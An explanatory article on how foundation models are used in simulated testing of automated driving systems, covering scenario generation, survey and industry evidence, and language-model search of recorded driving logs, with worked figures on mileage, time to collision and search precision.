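# Foundation models in autonomous driving testing: uses, reported benefits and effect on system performance

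## What a driving test consists of and what foundation models are

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. Before a company puts one on public roads without a driver, its testers look for situations in which the system drives badly. They do much of this work in simulation, where collisions hurt nobody. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun using foundation models in this testing. A foundation model is a large model, pretrained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks by prompting or further training. The most familiar examples are the models behind today's chatbots. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) divides their uses in driving tests into generating scenarios, which means creating varied and dangerous situations that a tester can control,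 and analysing scenarios, which means assessing the risk and the vehicles' behaviour in them.

### Two designs of driving system

A modular ADS works in stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. An end-to-end ADS instead uses a single neural network to map sensor readings to a driving action or a path.

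The modular design helps engineers locate faults, but it is weak where one module passes its output to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may do well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and that a planner may work from a delayed or coarse summary that has lost information the sensors captured. Errors also pass between modules, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the planner will not know to brake. An end-to-end network avoids these handovers but gives engineers fewer points at which to inspect it. Many recent systems combine the two approaches. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes modular end-to-end systems such as UniAD, which keep recognisable perception, prediction and planning stages but train them together towards one objective.

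*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end learning is displacing the modular pipeline as the industry's main engineering and commercial strategy. This claim is more an argument than a measured result, and Gao and colleagues still credit modular software for much of the progress that made robotaxis possible. Testers have to work with both kinds of system. They can test a modular system's planner alone by giving it a list of objects, without images, but an end-to-end system needs the full camera or lidar input, so the test also depends on the quality of the simulated images.

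### Why road miles cannot settle the question

The obvious way to show that an ADS is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far that would be. Suppose a vehicle has a probability *r* of a fatality in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the vehicle must drive so far without a death that a system with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

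(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive roughly 435 million miles in total.

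Even the clean record shows only that the system is probably no worse than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock worked out two harder questions as well, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no event observed | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
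| The system's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With a 50% chance, the fatality figure drops to about 5 billion miles.

In 2016 these distances looked absurdly long, since the largest test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the current rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula gives a RAND distance of 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo has driven. Waymo still makes no statistical claim about deaths.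 It says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference, and it does not report fatalities as a separate category. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for Waymo, whose published comparison covers city streets and leaves out freeways.

Evidence from road driving is already strong for more common crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but it derives them from mandatory crash reports that others can check. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance industry body IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

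Miles already driven cannot show that the next version of the software is safe. Waymo's totals pool many releases, and a new release starts with no miles of its own. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, makes the related objection that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in the car beforehand, the contributor argues, so it is more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to that confidence. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and they depend heavily on evidence gathered before the first mile, much of which has to come from tests.

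### The parts of a test

A simulated driving test has four parts. The scenario describes the road, the traffic, the weather and the events over a short time, often well under a minute. The simulator is the program that runs the scenario; researchers often use CARLA, which renders city streets. The system under test is the ADS or one of its modules. The test oracle is the rule, program or model that determines whether the ADS passed.

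A run is divided into time steps, each a fraction of a second long. At each step, the simulator works out what the vehicle's sensors would register, or which objects are nearby, and passes this to the ADS. The ADS returns a path or a steering and braking command. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by one step, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends. The oracle checks the run either as it happens or afterwards from the record.

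*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) uses a widely cited definition in which a scene is the state of everything at one moment and a scenario is the development of at least two scenes over time. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the standard ISO/PAS 21448 the rule that a test case is a scenario plus criteria for passing and failing. A tool that produces thousands of dangerous scenes is therefore not enough for testing unless someone can say what the ADS should have done in them.

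### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Engineers need scenarios described in words for discussions with safety experts and in numbers for simulators. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) addresses these competing needs by defining three levels of description, which most of the field has adopted.

A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words, using an agreed vocabulary. A cut-in, for example, might be described as "on a two-lane motorway, a car in the right lane pulls out in front of the faster ADS vehicle in the left lane."

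A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. It may also include a probability distribution for each range and conditions that link the parameters. This example needs one such condition, because the description requires the car that pulls out to be the slower of the two.

A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Only at this level can a simulator run it.

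| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ADS vehicle | 25 to 35 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the car pulling out | 15 to 30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Gap when that car crosses the lane marking | 10 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 3 s |

The number of scenarios rises sharply from the second level to the third. Ten values for each of four parameters give 10,000 concrete scenarios. Six more parameters with ten values each, covering the curve of the road, the rain, the light and a third vehicle, bring the total to ten billion. Running these one after another at one second each would take more than 300 years.

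Engineers can also work through the levels in the opposite direction, from recorded driving to logical scenarios. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how they can record a motorway drive, pick out a real cut-in with its measured speeds and gap, and check whether the values fall within the ranges of an existing logical scenario. If none fits, they write a new one. Logical scenarios can also come from regulations. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a manufacturer that derived them for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. The same paper divides the lowest level into scenarios that fix a set of attributes and scenarios that fix the full trajectories. The values in the table define a scenario of the first kind. They do not specify the exact curve that the car follows between the lanes,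 so two simulators may fill it in differently.

Menzel and colleagues concluded by calling for new methods and tools to generate functional scenarios and convert them into concrete ones. In 2018 that conversion was largely manual. Because it is in effect translation from English into code, testers quickly took an interest in language models.

### Open loop, closed loop and time to collision

Suppose the concrete cut-in was recorded while a human was driving. An open-loop test feeds the recorded sensor data to the ADS and records what it would do, but its decisions don't affect what happens next. The usual score is the average distance between the positions the ADS planned for the next few seconds and those the human driver reached. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but the score is a poor guide to safety. A planner that brakes earlier than the human did will score badly even though it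 may be the safer driver, and a planner that stays within half a metre of the human's path may still clip the other car. Guan and colleagues conclude that such distances give only limited evidence of safe driving. They often fail to capture collision avoidance, rule compliance or recovery from the system's own mistakes.

Recovery from errors matters most for systems that learned by imitating people. A small steering error takes the vehicle to a position that hardly occurs in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. This drift never appears in an open-loop test, because the recording puts the vehicle back in the human's position at every step. In a closed-loop test, the scene responds to what the ADS does, so errors can build up and the gap shrinks if the vehicle brakes late. However, somebody has to model the other road users, and their reactions are only as realistic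 as the model. Some benchmarks combine the two approaches by letting the ADS's plan move its own vehicle while the surrounding traffic follows the recording.

The commonest measure of how close a run came to a crash is time to collision (TTC), the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed. In the concrete cut-in above, the gap is 20 m and the ADS vehicle is 8 m/s faster, so

TTC = 20 m / (30 − 22) m/s = 2.5 s

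If neither vehicle changes speed, they will collide in two and a half seconds, which is their time to collision (TTC). A simple oracle might fail every run in which TTC falls below some threshold, or include TTC in a longer rule-based driving score.

TTC misses some dangerous situations. A car driving 5 m behind another, both at 30 m/s, has no closing speed and so no finite TTC, but it is dangerously close. Two situations with the same TTC can also differ in danger. To avoid a crash, the ADS must lose its closing speed within the gap, which takes a steady deceleration of the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. For a closing speed of 8 m/s and a gap of 20 m, this is 8² / (2 × 20) = 1.6 m/s², which is gentle braking. A closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 50 m give the same TTC of 2.5 s but require 4 m/s², which is firm braking. Testers therefore often report TTC together with required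 deceleration and post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

### How testers made scenarios before foundation models

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, sort the older methods into knowledge-based, search-based and data-driven.

In knowledge-based methods, experts write scenarios by hand or define a vocabulary of roads, vehicles and manoeuvres that a program combines. The resulting scenarios are easy to explain and to trace to a requirement, but experts differ in how much detail they include and can only write down what they think of. Testers can choose concrete values with established techniques, such as testing at the edges of each range. Menzel and colleagues note that testers cannot tell from these techniques when coverage is good enough.

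Search-based methods use an optimisation algorithm to choose the values. A genetic algorithm, for instance, starts with perhaps fifty random versions of the cut-in, runs them all, and keeps those with the lowest TTC. It then combines their values, changes a few at random, runs the new batch, and repeats this for many rounds. This finds failures much faster than a grid would. However, every candidate needs a simulation run, and the algorithm can only vary the parameters of the logical scenario it started with. It cannot put a mattress on the road, for example, if the scenario has no parameter for one. Without added constraints, it may return a hundred near-copies of one failure, or move towards crashes that no driver could avoid. At one extreme of the ranges above, with a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the ADS would need to brake at 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on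 a dry road.

Data-driven methods take scenarios from recorded traffic, either directly or by training a model that imitates it. Their great strength is that the behaviour is real. But the events testers most want are rare, which is the same problem that underlies the RAND figures, and many never occur in a given dataset.

These complaints also appear in a survey by Liao and colleagues of 100 people who work on ADS testing. The survey identified seven unmet needs, including a greater variety of rare and difficult cases and a smaller gap between simulation and the road. Two of the seven concern foundation models themselves, and one of those is the quality of the test cases that language models write. The sample leans towards academia, with 59% of respondents from research institutes.

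### Four kinds of foundation model

Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models that learn from very large and varied datasets, mostly without human labels, and then serve many purposes. Four kinds of foundation model matter for driving tests.

A language model reads and writes text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a network design that computes how much each earlier token should count towards the prediction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made the approach widely known. Because the training text includes a great deal of program code, a language model can turn a sentence about a cut-in into a script for a simulator, written in a formal scenario language such as Scenic or OpenSCENARIO. The training does not guarantee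 that the script will run or that it describes the cut-in the tester had in mind.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It usually consists of a language model with an added vision encoder. The encoder converts each image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. A tester can show the model a clip and ask whether the white van signalled before it changed lanes. Gao and colleagues reserve the term "multimodal large language model" for systems that also accept inputs such as audio or depth readings, but the distinction is loose.

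A diffusion model generates images, video or vehicle paths by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. In training, developers gradually add random noise to real examples, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that it can subtract it. A short set of equations determines how much noise is added at each step. A text description, a road map or a sketch of where the vehicles should be can steer the result. The same method can generate an image of a wet junction or ten plausible paths for a car about to pull out.

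A world model predicts how a scene will look or develop next, given the actions taken in it. Early versions had an encoder that compressed each camera frame into a short code, and a memory network that predicted the next code. Newer ones often use a diffusion model or a language model for one of these parts, so the three types of model overlap. Unlike a video generator, a world model bases its predictions on actions, so if the ADS brakes, the predicted road ahead should change accordingly. A good enough world model could therefore serve as the simulator in a closed-loop test.

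### Adapting a model to the task

None of these models is ready to write a valid test without adaptation. The easiest method is prompting with examples. The tester gives the model instructions, then two or three descriptions, each paired with a correct script, and finally the new description. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It takes minutes to set up and works with models that are available only as an online service. But everything must fit into the input, and the examples influence the output, so a model shown three motorway scripts may well write another motorway script.

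Retrieval gives the model passages from reference material that is too long to include in every prompt, such as the scenario language's manual, the highway code or a library of earlier scripts. A program splits the material into passages and stores a vector representing the content of each. When a request arrives, the program finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the request's and adds them to the prompt. For the cut-in, these might be the manual's page on lane changes and a working script for an overtaking manoeuvre. This gives the model facts that it never learned or learned in an outdated form, but if the search picks the wrong passage, the model will usually rely on it as well.

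Fine-tuning goes further and continues the training on examples of the task, which changes the weights. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many groups use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and learn only a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 there are 16.8 million weights. With *r* = 8 the two thin matrices hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The saving puts fine-tuning within reach of a university laboratory with a single graphics card, at least for the smaller open models. It does not supply the examples. Somebody still has to collect several hundred or several thousand correct pairs of descriptions and scripts, and a model that has seen only cut-ins in that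 collection may get worse at everything else.

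## Choosing which testing jobs to give to a foundation model

A test team could use a foundation model to search recordings, write scenarios, generate camera images or grade the driving. These jobs differ in how much work they save and in how easily a tester can catch the model's mistakes. The broadest evidence on what testers have chosen so far comes from the survey by Liao and colleagues, who believe it is the first to ask ADS testers about foundation models.

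### Who answered the survey

Liao and colleagues talked for six hours with four professionals from two car companies and a research institute, then wrote a questionnaire of 107 questions. They sent it to people in their own networks and to 5,200 email addresses, most of them collected from software projects on GitHub. Many of the 206 responses were incomplete, and some came from people who did no testing, such as vehicle dispatchers. Two of the researchers each picked the 90 best responses, agreed on 88 and settled the rest by discussion. Ten pilot responses from their own contacts brought the total to 100.

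Of the 100 respondents, 41 work for companies and 59 for research institutes. Each respondent answered for the kind of system they knew best, which was modular for 80 and end-to-end for 20. The researchers acknowledge that testers on confidential commercial projects may be under-represented because they are hard to reach through GitHub.

### What the respondents reported

Most respondents still do not use foundation models for testing. Among those working on modular systems, 26.25% use language models and 12.5% use vision foundation models, which usually means large pretrained models for images. Among those working on end-to-end systems, 25% use vision models and fewer use language models. Respondents use language models mainly to generate scenarios and vision models mainly to retrain the driving system.

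Liao and colleagues give most of these results as percentages, but the numbers behind them are easy to work out:

| Result | Reported share | Number that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Modular testers who use language models | 26.25% | 21 of 80 |
| Modular testers who use vision models | 12.5% | 10 of 80 |
| End-to-end testers who use vision models | 25% | 5 of 20 |
| Users who generate scenarios with language models | 67.86% | 19 of 28 |
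| Users who retrain with vision models | 60.71% | 17 of 28 |
| Responses that call generated scenarios inaccurate | 76.19% | 16 of 21 |
| Users who have trouble joining text with sensor data | 42.85% | 9 of 21 |

Respondents who had worked with foundation models also used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about them, including one that language models improve testing capability compared with other methods. Agreement averaged 65.5% for the statements about language models and was lower for those about vision models.

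Respondents were more specific in their complaints, describing scenarios that break the laws of physics, ignore traffic rules or contradict themselves. A car might reach 100 mph instantly from a standstill, or be described as both stopped at a junction and moving forward. One respondent said that getting a satisfactory critical scenario from a language model takes repeated changes and checks. Sensor data is a problem because a model trained on text cannot read a camera image or a lidar scan directly. Somebody has to describe the scene in words first, and the description leaves out distances and shapes that the test may depend on.

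### What the figures can bear

These responses are all opinions. Liao and colleagues did not ask testers how many failures they had found with and without a language model. A respondent who agrees that the model improves testing may mean that it exposed a dangerous flaw, or only that it saved an afternoon of scripting.

The 65.5% figure is even weaker because it combines ratings of two statements, one about testing and one about whether an ADS that contains a language model performs better than other systems. If the figure is a plain average of the two, agreement with the testing statement could be anywhere from 31% to 100%.

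The groups are also small. If two or three of the five end-to-end testers who use vision models had answered differently, the gap between them and the modular testers would have disappeared. Even in a random sample, 16 out of 21 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%. The 21 may also not all be different people. The paper reports 27 participants in the follow-up stage, but its percentages for general complaints about testing fit 73 answers, so some people probably answered several times.

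The finding that testers use vision models mainly for retraining is also hard to interpret. Liao and colleagues define vision models as models "for describing and modeling vehicle characteristics", which would cover a simulation of a car's suspension. Elsewhere in the paper, their examples are SAM, which picks out objects in an image, and DINO, which learns to represent images without labels. If respondents saw the paper's definition, they may have had quite different tools in mind.

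The complaint about inaccurate scenarios deserves more weight than the praise because it comes with concrete examples and studies that used other methods report the same fault. But three-quarters is the share of responses that mention inaccurate scenarios, not the share of scenarios that are inaccurate. The responses also predate the models of 2026, which may make fewer such mistakes.

### What researchers have studied

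The research literature shows a similar pattern to the survey. Gao and colleagues searched Google Scholar for work published between October 2022 and May 2025, including preprints, and reviewed 345 papers. Of these, 93 are about generating scenarios and 56 are about analysing them. The rest cover datasets, simulators, competitions and background.

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides a second count, narrower in scope. The researchers cut 8,906 search results down to a few dozen relevant studies, then followed up their references and citations to reach 91. Language models appear in 33 of these studies and diffusion models in 28. The researchers sort the work into six tasks, of which five produce or alter scenarios and only one interprets them. This count overlaps with the first, so adding the two would count some studies twice.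 It also includes studies of older generative networks, which were trained from scratch for one purpose and are not foundation models.

Song and colleagues found that 67 of the 91 studies refer only to the ADS as a whole, so it is unclear which module or function they are meant to test. This matters when choosing a tool, because a scenario that is difficult for the planner may not test whether the cameras can detect a pedestrian at dusk.

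In *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) grouped studies of language models by stage of testing. Scenario generation is again the most common use, and few studies use a language model to assess the ADS after a run. The reviewers found none that used one to build or maintain a scenario database. A language model could check new scenarios for errors, remove duplicates and report which regulations the database covers. Removing duplicates would help with an old weakness of search-based testing, which tends to produce many near-copies of the same failure.

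The number of papers on a testing job is a poor guide to its value. Generating scenarios is convenient to study because a research group needs little more than access to an online language model and a free simulator such as CARLA. The focus on generating scenarios can also skew the tests. Gao and colleagues note that systems that turn crash reports and regulations into tests often concentrate on rare cases and neglect common driving situations, which a test programme also has to cover.

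### What companies do

Industry had taken up much less of this by 2025. Zhao and colleagues list nine organisations that used language models in scenario-based testing, and describe this work as early and exploratory. Six, including Huawei and the simulation company Applied Intuition, used the models to generate scenarios. Two German organisations, dSPACE and Fraunhofer, used them to automate tests, and the British driving-software developer Wayve used them to generate data.

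The same review reports one of the few numerical comparisons from a company. Engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm used language models in a hazard analysis, where a team lists what could go wrong before it writes any tests. For one automatic emergency braking function, they identified 20% more hazardous scenarios than with manual methods. This figure only counts the scenarios listed and does not show that a vehicle failed in any of the extra ones.

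Developers' more recent announcements are mostly about generating sensor data. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that produces camera and lidar data for its simulator. One published demonstration starts from a real encounter with a car going the wrong way and continues in generated images. The company also bases driving, simulation and evaluation on a single foundation model, according to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). Wayve launched a world model called GAIA-3 in December 2025, partly to test what would happen in dangerous variations of a scene. Wayve said the model had cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. That figure is hard to use without the rates themselves, because it could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

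These companies know their systems better than any outside researcher, but they also promote them and publish little that would allow a comparison. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes a realism score of 99.7% from the Canadian developer Waabi, which the company measured by its own method, and notes that other companies do not share similar measurements.

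Waymo (2026) wrote in August that VLMs reason well at a high level but are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. The company was describing their use in driving, where it pairs them with faster software that controls the car. Speed matters less in testing, since a model can search recordings overnight, but poor spatial awareness matters just as much, because many judgements about a test depend on whether a gap was two metres or four.

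*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. They mostly spoke of world models and AI-assisted generation as things they expected or suggested, so their accounts are more tentative than the announcements. One engineering manager warned that critical scenarios from AI or optimisation can become unrealistic, which was also the main complaint in the survey. None of the interviewees described an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is realistic or complete enough. With only nine interviewees, seven of them contacts of the research team, this is also a small and selective sample.

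*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports how 21 practitioners at one car company assessed 17 published testing methods. Only two of the methods were in the generative model category. One edits road images with a diffusion model to confuse lane detection, and the practitioners thought it valuable because they could restrict the change to what the cameras see. The other uses a VLM to choose the most dangerous vehicle in a scene, then diffusion models to plan its path and produce video from several cameras. The practitioners called this method promising but expected it to need a lot of engineering to fit their existing tools.

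However, the company was already working with VLMs to extract scenarios from its data. Many of its scenarios were still recorded logs that its engineers could not freely query or alter. For a team in that position, a better way to search its existing data may be more useful than a generator whose output it cannot yet run.

### Matching the job to the model

A team can compare the jobs by asking how it would notice a mistake. If a language model writes a script that does not run, the simulator returns an error message. Zhao and colleagues describe several systems that feed this message back to the model so that it can correct the script. A script that runs but describes the wrong manoeuvre produces no error message, so somebody still has to watch the result.

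When a foundation model searches recordings, testers can dismiss an irrelevant clip in a few seconds, but they will not see a relevant clip that the model misses. Before relying on the search, the team therefore needs some recordings that people have already reviewed by hand, so it can check what the model missed.

Judging the driving carries the greatest risk, because a model that wrongly passes a dangerous run hides the failure the test should have exposed. Testers have good reason to start with searching and script writing, where people can inspect what the model produces, and to base verdicts on measured quantities such as TTC until they have compared the model's judgements with experts'.

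Data protection and traceability also affect the choice. Sending recorded drives to an outside online service may break data protection rules. A team can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but the hardware is expensive. The safety standard ISO 21448 also requires testers to be able to trace where a scenario came from. Zhao and colleagues point out that language models often cannot produce a justification for a particular scenario. They also cite a case in which GPT-4 returned inconsistent simulator settings for identical prompts. The team should therefore store the source material, the model version and the finished script with every test, as well as the prompt.

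The table lists the main jobs. Its entries come mostly from the reviews by Zhao and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, and from the practitioners' comments above. The last column gives a typical fault for each job, because no study has ranked the faults across all of them.

| Job | Input | Kind of model | What speaks for it | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List possible hazards | Description of the driving function | Language model | 20% more hazardous scenarios than manual work in one braking case | Inaccurate entries that an expert must correct |
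| Find cases in recordings | Video or sensor logs, with a request in words | VLM | Testers need not write database queries | Errors in busy scenes with several moving objects |
| Label recordings | Camera images | VLM | Less labelling by hand | Labels for objects that are not there |
| Write runnable scenarios | Descriptions, crash reports or traffic rules | Language model | The simulator catches some of the errors | Code that does not run, or events that break the laws of physics |
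| Steer surrounding traffic | Map, vehicles' past movements, and a goal or risk level | Diffusion model, sometimes with a language model | The model learns how vehicles move from real traffic | Dangerous behaviour that is not typical of real drivers |
| Generate camera and lidar data | Recorded scenes, road layouts and vehicle paths | Diffusion model or world model | An end-to-end system can face situations that nobody has recorded | Materials and reflections that differ from real sensor readings |
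| Screen scenarios for realism | Scenario file converted into text | Language model | Fewer poor scenarios take up simulator time | Biased selection |
| Judge the driving | Record of the run, as text or images | Language model or VLM | The model can consider weather and traffic as well as distances | Wrong judgements about safety or the law |
| Make images for retraining | Description of a rare condition | Image generator, often a diffusion model | Object detectors improved on real images after training on one synthetic bad-weather set | Images that do not match the description |

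## Finding test cases in recorded driving

According to an estimate on the software page of *RefAV*, a Carnegie Mellon University project on searching driving logs, a test vehicle with a full set of cameras and lidar produces about 4 terabytes of data an hour. Most of that data shows the car driving straight down a lane. A tester who wants to know how an ADS handles a cyclist on its right during a turn may need a few seconds out of thousands of hours of recordings.

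The older method is to label the logs with tags such as "decelerating" or "turning left" and then query the database. *Why Braking?* (2025) calls this "tagging-and-searching". It works if somebody thought of the right tag beforehand. Some developers also flag events automatically, as Waymo does with a system called Critic. Foundation models add two methods. A language model can turn a request in plain language into a search program, or a pretrained model can turn each scene into a vector so that testers can group similar scenes and run a few from each group.

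### From a request to a program

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026) introduces RefProg, a method that writes programs. Suppose a tester asks for "a cyclist overtakes on the right while the car turns". RefProg first runs a perception program over each log to produce tracks, each of which records one object's class, position, size and heading over time.

Separately, a language model receives the request, the list of object classes, some example programs and the descriptions of a library of small handwritten functions. Each function takes a set of tracks and returns those that meet a condition, together with the times when they meet it. One function finds turning vehicles, another finds objects within a given distance on a given side, and a few combine results with "and", "or" and "not". The language model writes a short Python program that calls these functions, and the computer runs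 it on the tracks. For the cyclist, a correct program might narrow down a 15-second log like this:

| Filter | What remains in an invented log |
|---|---|
| Keep only cyclists | 3 of 60 tracks |
| Keep cyclists within 3 m of the car's right side | 1 cyclist, from 4 to 8 s |
| Keep the times when the car is turning | The same cyclist, from 5 to 8 s |
| Keep cyclists who are first behind the car's front and later ahead of it | The same cyclist, from 5 to 8 s |

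The last filter is easy to get wrong. A cyclist is never behind and ahead at the same moment, so a program that joins the two conditions with "and" returns nothing. The supplement to *RefAV* shows a similar mistake. When asked for a vehicle that starts to change lanes and then goes back, the model wrote a program that searched for acceleration to the left and to the right at the same time. Another request was for a bus that hides a red traffic light. No function could check the light, so the model noted this in a comment and wrote a program that searched only for buses directly ahead in the same lane.

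Testers can avoid the problem with sequences by writing the query in temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) applies this method to 850 logs and some dashcam footage. The search can be repeated and inspected, but someone has to write the formula.

*Chat2Scenario* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had already used a language model to extract scenarios from recorded traffic, and packaged the method as a web app. *Why Braking?* criticizes Chat2Scenario and RefAV for using the model mainly as a translator and neglecting its ability to reason about a scene. Using the model this way has practical advantages, though. An engineer can read the program, and RefProg calls the model only once per description, however many logs there are to search. On the benchmark, RefProg cost $13.89 with GPT-5.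 Giving GPT-5 the tracks from every log and asking it for the matches cost $77.59, and having the smaller GPT-5-mini caption each tracked object at each time step cost $150.64.

### How far the search is from perfect

Davidson and colleagues tested these methods on Argoverse 2, a public set of 1,000 driving logs, each 15 to 20 seconds long. They paired the logs with 407 different descriptions to make 10,000 queries. The described event occurs in 7,910 of these pairs. A language model produced most of the descriptions by combining 28 functions into programs and putting each program into words. People then spent 200 hours checking and correcting the results.

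The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and measures whether the search returned the right objects at the right times. At each of 19 levels of strictness about position, it takes

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

and then averages the results. Detection accuracy falls with every missed object and every false one. Association accuracy falls when the tracker confuses one object with another over time.

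| Method | Score with a tracker's output | Score with human-checked tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Return every object | – | 13.3 |
| Return every object of the requested class | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Compare image crops with the request | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Caption each object, then compare the text | 20.2 | – |
| Give GPT-5 the tracks and the request | 37.2 | – |
| Generated program (RefProg) | 50.1 | 64.8 |

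Even with human-checked tracks, RefProg scores 35 points below perfect, and it loses another 15 points when it uses a tracker's output. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the programs. Both scores probably overstate the method's accuracy, because nearly all the reference answers came from programs built with the same kind of functions that RefProg uses. On nuPrompt, a dataset from another group, RefProg narrowly beat the best specially trained system, by 0.265 to 0.259 on the main tracking score, when both used the same object detector.

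Eight teams entered a competition on the benchmark in 2025. The winner scored 53.4, and the top three teams all built on RefProg. The runner-up's method, described in *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025), sent error messages back to the language model so it could fix its code.

For 2026 the organisers raised the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both matching and non-matching logs. The leaderboard in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists RefProg at 26.27 and the winner at 38.50 on this harder test. Scores are not comparable between years, but the drop suggests that RefProg had done well partly because most of the earlier requests could be answered from tracks alone.

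Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose team placed third, measured the effect of each improvement in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*. Their first programs, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.14 on the validation logs. Repairing broken tracks raised the score to 24.04. The largest gain, to 31.46, came from a better function library, which people still had to revise and implement. It included functions that query a VLM about things such as traffic lights and road surfaces. The team then ran each program on real logs and gave the language model a summary of the results so that it could correct reversed relationships or overly strict thresholds. This raised the score to 33.96, and rewording the requests raised it to 34.99.

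Deng and colleagues also used a VLM, but as a final check that discards a result if the video does not show the event. Their entry scored 27.91, less than two points above RefProg. This check can remove false hits but cannot recover an event that the program missed.

### What a missed event costs

Precision is the share of returned clips that are correct. Recall is the share of all matching clips in the store that the search returns. Suppose a store of 100,000 clips contains 20 in which a cyclist overtakes on the right while the car turns, and the tester tries a strict search and a loose one:

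| | Strict search | Loose search |
|---|---|---|
| Clips returned | 50 | 400 |
| Correct clips | 16 | 19 |
| Precision | 16 / 50 = 32% | 19 / 400 = 4.75% |
| Recall | 16 / 20 = 80% | 19 / 20 = 95% |
| Time to dismiss false hits, at 10 s each | 6 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Events missed | 4 | 1 |

The loose search has much lower precision, but it finds three more events for about an hour of extra work. That hour is worthwhile if the ADS would hit the cyclist in one of those three events.

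Each missed scenario matters more when the event is rare. *PlannerForge* (2026) tests searches of a scenario database with 200 plain-language requests, 29.5% of which match exactly one scenario. Recall for each of these requests is therefore either 100% or zero.

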